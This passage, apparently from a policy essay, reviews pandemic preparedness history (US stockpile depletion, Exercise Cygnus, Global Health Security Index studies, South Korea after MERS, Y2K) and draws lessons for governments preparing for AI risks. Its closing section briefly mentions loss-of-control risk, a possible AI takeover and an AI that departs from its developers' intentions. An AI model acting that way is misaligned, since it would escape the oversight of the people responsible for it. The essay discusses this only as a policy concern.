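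Congress approved about $6.1 billion in two instalments. In December 2006 it also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market.

### What was left by 2019

Some of the supplies were used within a few years and not replaced on any scale. Bloomberg News, quoted by The Daily Wire, reported that the 2006 money added 104 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out about 95% of airborne particles, to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. The stockpile sent out 85 million N95s during the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. A federally backed task force and the manufacturers' trade association advised the government to replace them, according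 to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*. Fortune (2020) reports that about 13 million were left when COVID-19 began. The health department thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic.

The stockpile's managers instead concentrated their budget of about $600 million a year on lifesaving drugs and equipment, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). The New York Times later reported that anthrax vaccine alone had taken nearly half the budget for most of the 2010s. This is a fairly clear case of crowding out, but preparing for a terrorist attack took money from preparing for a pandemic, not from ordinary healthcare.

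The monitoring lapsed too. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), from Congress's audit office, found that expert reviews had guided the stockpile's purchases from 2015 to 2019, until the health department reorganised the expert group and suspended the reviews. In 2018 the White House folded a pandemic unit it had set up after the West African Ebola epidemic into another office. In 2019 the government wound down PREDICT, a programme prompted by the bird flu scare to look for dangerous animal viruses abroad. HHS OIG's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond* (2023), the health department inspector general's audit of the first half of 2020, concluded that the stockpile had not been positioned to respond to the pandemic.

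BARDA lasted, with its own staff and an annual budget, and in 2020 it helped pay for several COVID-19 vaccines, including Moderna's. Officials working on the 2005 plan had also studied how American cities closed schools and banned gatherings in 1918, and this work led to federal guidance in 2007 that influenced the closures of 2020. The bird flu warnings did build lasting capacity, mostly in the form of an office and some knowledge, but the masks, which someone had to keep paying to replace, ran out.

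### Panic and neglect

Public health experts call this pattern a cycle of panic and neglect. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, used the phrase in *A World at Risk*. The report was published in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. CIDRAP's *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps* quotes the board as writing that "we ramp up efforts when there is a serious threat" and then quickly forget. Governments had implemented many of the recommendations of earlier panels poorly or not at all. The board set seven urgent actions, with progress to be checked by September 2020.

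The WHO speech *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* warned that a pandemic could kill up to 80 million people and erase 5% of the global economy. As a current example of the cycle, it noted that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but only modest amounts on preparing Uganda and other neighbours.

The cycle is easy to see in the emergency money that the US Congress approved:

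| Disease | Date | Emergency money |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu | December 2005 and June 2006 | $6.1 billion |
| H1N1 flu | June 2009 | $7.7 billion |
| Ebola | December 2014 | $5.4 billion |
| Zika | September 2016 | $1.1 billion |
| COVID-19 (first package) | March 2020 | $8.3 billion |

Only the bird flu money came before the disease had infected anyone in the United States. The other four packages funded responses to outbreaks already under way.

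Regular funding shrank between emergencies. Federal preparedness grants to state and local health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002, after the anthrax letters, to $675 million in 2019. Grants for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $265 million. Both cuts were larger after adjusting for inflation. These grants paid for epidemiologists and laboratory staff, whom health departments need in the first week of an outbreak and can't hire that quickly.

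Any total for pandemic preparedness spending is approximate. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that agencies often pay for pandemic planning from their general budgets, and that spending on vaccine factories also helps with ordinary flu.

In 2016, while Congress spent seven months arguing over Zika, the Obama administration moved $589 million to the response, most of it left over from Ebola. The money was easy to move because the same agencies handled both diseases with the same kind of budget.

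### Exercise Cygnus

The British government simulated an H2N2 flu pandemic from 18 to 20 October 2016, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Exercise Cygnus 18*. The officials who ran the exercise warned that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters says in *Lloyd*, an article in a local government magazine, that the government then withheld the lessons from councils, which run much of the social care that a pandemic would overwhelm.

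Cygnus led to 22 recommendations. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight were still incomplete in Scotland when COVID-19 arrived, including fitting protective masks to staff and expanding social care.

One well-documented reason for the delay is that officials were preparing in 2018 and 2019 for the possibility that Britain would leave the European Union without a deal, which could have caused shortages of food, fuel and medicine. According to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, the official inquiry found that this took resources away from pandemic preparedness. The Cygnus work was already two years behind schedule by 2019, and the no-deal planning delayed it further.

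The delay that no-deal Brexit planning caused to pandemic preparation is better evidence of crowding out than anything in the AI dispute, because investigators could trace which staff moved and which work stopped. But Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that the no-deal planning had also helped, since it taught his department how medicines reached British hospitals, which it needed to know in the spring of 2020.

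The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the government for planning around flu. Its *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, covers exercises going back to 2003, so the country had rehearsed. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, the inquiry wants governments to publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six.

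### Did better-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019, a month after the board's warning, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first. At first, high-scoring countries seemed to have more deaths from COVID-19, though they should have had fewer if preparation works. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 and found a correlation of +0.31, on a scale from −1 to +1 where a positive number means that higher-scoring countries had more deaths. For the WHO's own evaluations, the correlation was +0.37.

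Differences in death reporting and age could produce this result. Countries with good laboratories detect more of the deaths the virus causes. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* estimates that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. Rich countries also have older populations, and the virus was far more likely to kill old people.

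Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for differences in testing and age across 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the normal number, which don't depend on testing. They then calculated how many deaths each country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate, and divided its excess deaths by that figure. A country with 1,500 excess deaths and a calculated figure of 1,000 has a ratio of 1.5, whether its people are young or old. The age correction changed the correlation between index scores and excess deaths from +0.11, which could easily be chance, to −0.39.

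That reversal is not conclusive. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess-death estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, the relationship did not hold. Many countries keep poor records of deaths, so every estimate for them comes partly from a model. Some of the researchers also worked for a co-publisher of the Index.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, had already corrected for under-reporting and age in 177 countries, using estimates from the same institute as Ledesma and colleagues' main analysis. They also adjusted for national income, obesity, smoking and other factors, and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died. None of their 12 preparedness measures was meaningfully related to either outcome, but countries with more trust in government and in other people had fewer infections.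 If the relationship is causal, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%.

Later studies have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. In major EU countries and the UK, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of +0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if it scored ten points higher. Islands averaged 59 deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere, whatever their scores, apparently because they could close their borders.

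Wealth is the hardest factor to separate from Index scores. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and found that those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The relationship weakened when they analysed rich countries and emerging economies separately, so the Index may partly measure how rich and well run countries are. *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) partly avoids this problem by following 191 countries over time. According to Boyd and colleagues, it found that childhood vaccination fell less where scores were higher.

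The details of Ledesma and colleagues' results are more useful than the overall score. A warning can persuade a government to write a plan, hold an exercise or buy supplies, and those parts of the Index had little to do with deaths:

| Part of the Index | Correlation with the death ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
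| Exercising the plans | −0.12 |
| Medical supplies and staff deployment | −0.11 |
| Emergency operations | −0.03 |

The last three correlations could be due to chance. These simple correlations also don't adjust for income, and outsiders can score a plan on paper more easily than they can tell whether anyone would follow it. Still, whatever protected people in 2020 was mostly not something a government can buy in the year after a warning.

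### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had a recent disaster to learn from. In May 2015 a businessman came home from the Middle East with MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. Doctors took more than a week to diagnose him, and the government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, so patients kept walking into them. There were 186 cases and 38 deaths. Public anger was intense, and the reforms that followed addressed particular failures:

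- Regulators gained the power to authorise new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency.
- Investigators could obtain infected people's phone-location and bank-card records.
- The health ministry had to tell the public where infected people had been.
- The disease control agency got more investigators, a round-the-clock operations centre and a more senior director.

South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. A week later officials asked companies to make tests, and on 4 February officials authorised the first one. By the end of the year about 900 people in South Korea had died of the disease, or fewer than 20 per million, compared with more than 1,000 per million in Britain and the United States.

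Britain had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in February 2016, in a smaller exercise called Alice, where participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing. Both countries therefore had warning of a coronavirus. South Korea's parliament changed the law after MERS killed people there and embarrassed the president, while the British exercise produced a list of actions.

The comparison slightly overstates the value of experience. South Korea's only land border is closed, so it could control arrivals almost as an island does. The effect of experience also fades. After Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak killed 44 people, Ontario bought some 55 million N95 masks, then let them expire. Canada had more than 400 COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020.

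### Warnings that came to nothing

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu that resembled the 1918 strain. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn, but no pandemic came. Officials stopped the programme in December after finding that the vaccine raised the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, by about one case per 100,000 people, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

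Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next administration, criticised officials for making several decisions at once, not for taking the virus seriously. The government could have manufactured the vaccine in the spring and waited for signs of spread before injecting anyone.

The 2009 flu became a pandemic, but a milder one than governments had feared. British planners published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and 457 people died. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of wasting public money and hiding its advisers' ties to drug companies. In 2011 an independent review chaired by Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. People who suspect that AI companies issue warnings to sell their products make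 a similar accusation, though AI companies, unlike the drug companies, are creating the source of the danger.

Evidence is mixed on whether unmet warnings reduce trust. In France, the share of adults who opposed vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010, though the 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign had other faults, such as bypassing family doctors. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricane evacuations in 1996, one of which proved unnecessary for many of them, and found that the false alarm had hardly affected their decisions about the next storm. In laboratory experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn,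 false alarms reduced trust modestly, and people trusted forecasts more and made better decisions when warnings included the probability of bad weather.

A false alarm therefore seems to do the most damage when the forecaster sounded certain or the response caused harm. The dangers in these studies recur every season, so people can learn how often the forecaster is right, which they cannot do with a warning about a single future catastrophe.

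### Y2K and the invisible success

Preparation that works can make a warning seem unfounded. In the 1990s, engineers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. American businesses and governments spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the problem had been a hoax.

The Y2K repairs may be why little broke, but Italy and South Korea did far less and also had few failures, so some of the money was probably wasted. Defenders of the spending answer that those countries used software that American firms had already fixed, depended less on old systems, and could repair faults as they appeared. Outcomes alone can't settle this kind of argument without a comparison to somebody who didn't prepare, and no such comparison would exist for a danger to all of humanity.

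### Since COVID-19

COVID-19, the worst pandemic in a century, should have ended the neglect of pandemic preparation. Governments did agree on a legally binding treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that the United States took no part in the final negotiations.

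No country can sign the Pandemic Agreement yet. According to PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas, it opens for signature only after governments adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that come from studying them. They missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex. In September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported a warning about delay from one of the agreement's original negotiators. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), from November, gives the new target as May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

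Funding has followed the old pattern too. The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare, received pledges of $2 billion against a proposed $10.5 billion, according to a paper for T20 Brasil, the G20's network of think tanks. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, less than five years after BARDA had helped to produce an mRNA vaccine for COVID-19. BARDA, which was created in response to bird flu, still existed, but the people running it had different priorities.

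### What carries over to AI

The experience of the American stockpile and BARDA is a reason to ask who will pay for any AI measure in its fifth year. An office that does useful work every month, as Britain's AI Security Institute does for cyber defence, is more likely to be funded for that long than a single round of training grants.

Neustadt and Fineberg's advice applies well to AI because AI forecasts are so uncertain. A government can build the means to respond and wait for evidence before using them. Ron Wyden's unemployment bill would work this way. It would lengthen benefits only if unemployment rose sharply, so it would cost very little if the warning proved wrong.

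Cygnus is a reason to prepare for more than one scenario. British planners had a plan for flu when they needed one for any fast-spreading disease. Offices that check AI models for bioweapons and loss-of-control risks could be similarly unready for a wave of fraud or a collapse in graduate hiring. The Brexit episode also suggests that the next crisis, such as a war or a recession, may pull more staff away from AI preparation than the argument between the two AI camps has.

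AI has not had an equivalent of MERS, a disaster small enough to survive and similar enough to the feared one to learn from. The closest so far are the model break-ins of summer 2026. They prompted more specific demands from Congress than three years of statements about AI risk had, but Congress has not yet passed laws in response, as South Korea's parliament did after MERS.

The comparison with AI fails in important ways. Flu pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so experts could say that another was a matter of time and estimate how bad it might be. Nobody can do that for an AI takeover, which has no precedent, so a sceptical minister can be offered only arguments. Doctors also broadly agreed that the response to a virus was to test, isolate, treat and vaccinate. The leaders of Britain's AI institute have warned that there is no agreed remedy for an AI that departs from its developers'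 intentions, so it is unclear what a government should stockpile.

Warnings about AI job losses are closer to the pandemic case. Earlier waves of automation and foreign competition left decades of data, and researchers can study the mixed results of the retraining, wage insurance and unemployment benefits that governments have tried. A labour ministry warned about job losses in 2025 was therefore in roughly the same position as a health ministry warned about a pandemic in 2005.

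Governments cannot stop viruses from mutating, so health officials could only prepare for a pandemic. But companies choose to build advanced AI, and governments could try to stop them. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe may reasonably put pausing development ahead of preparation, an option that people worried about bird flu never had.
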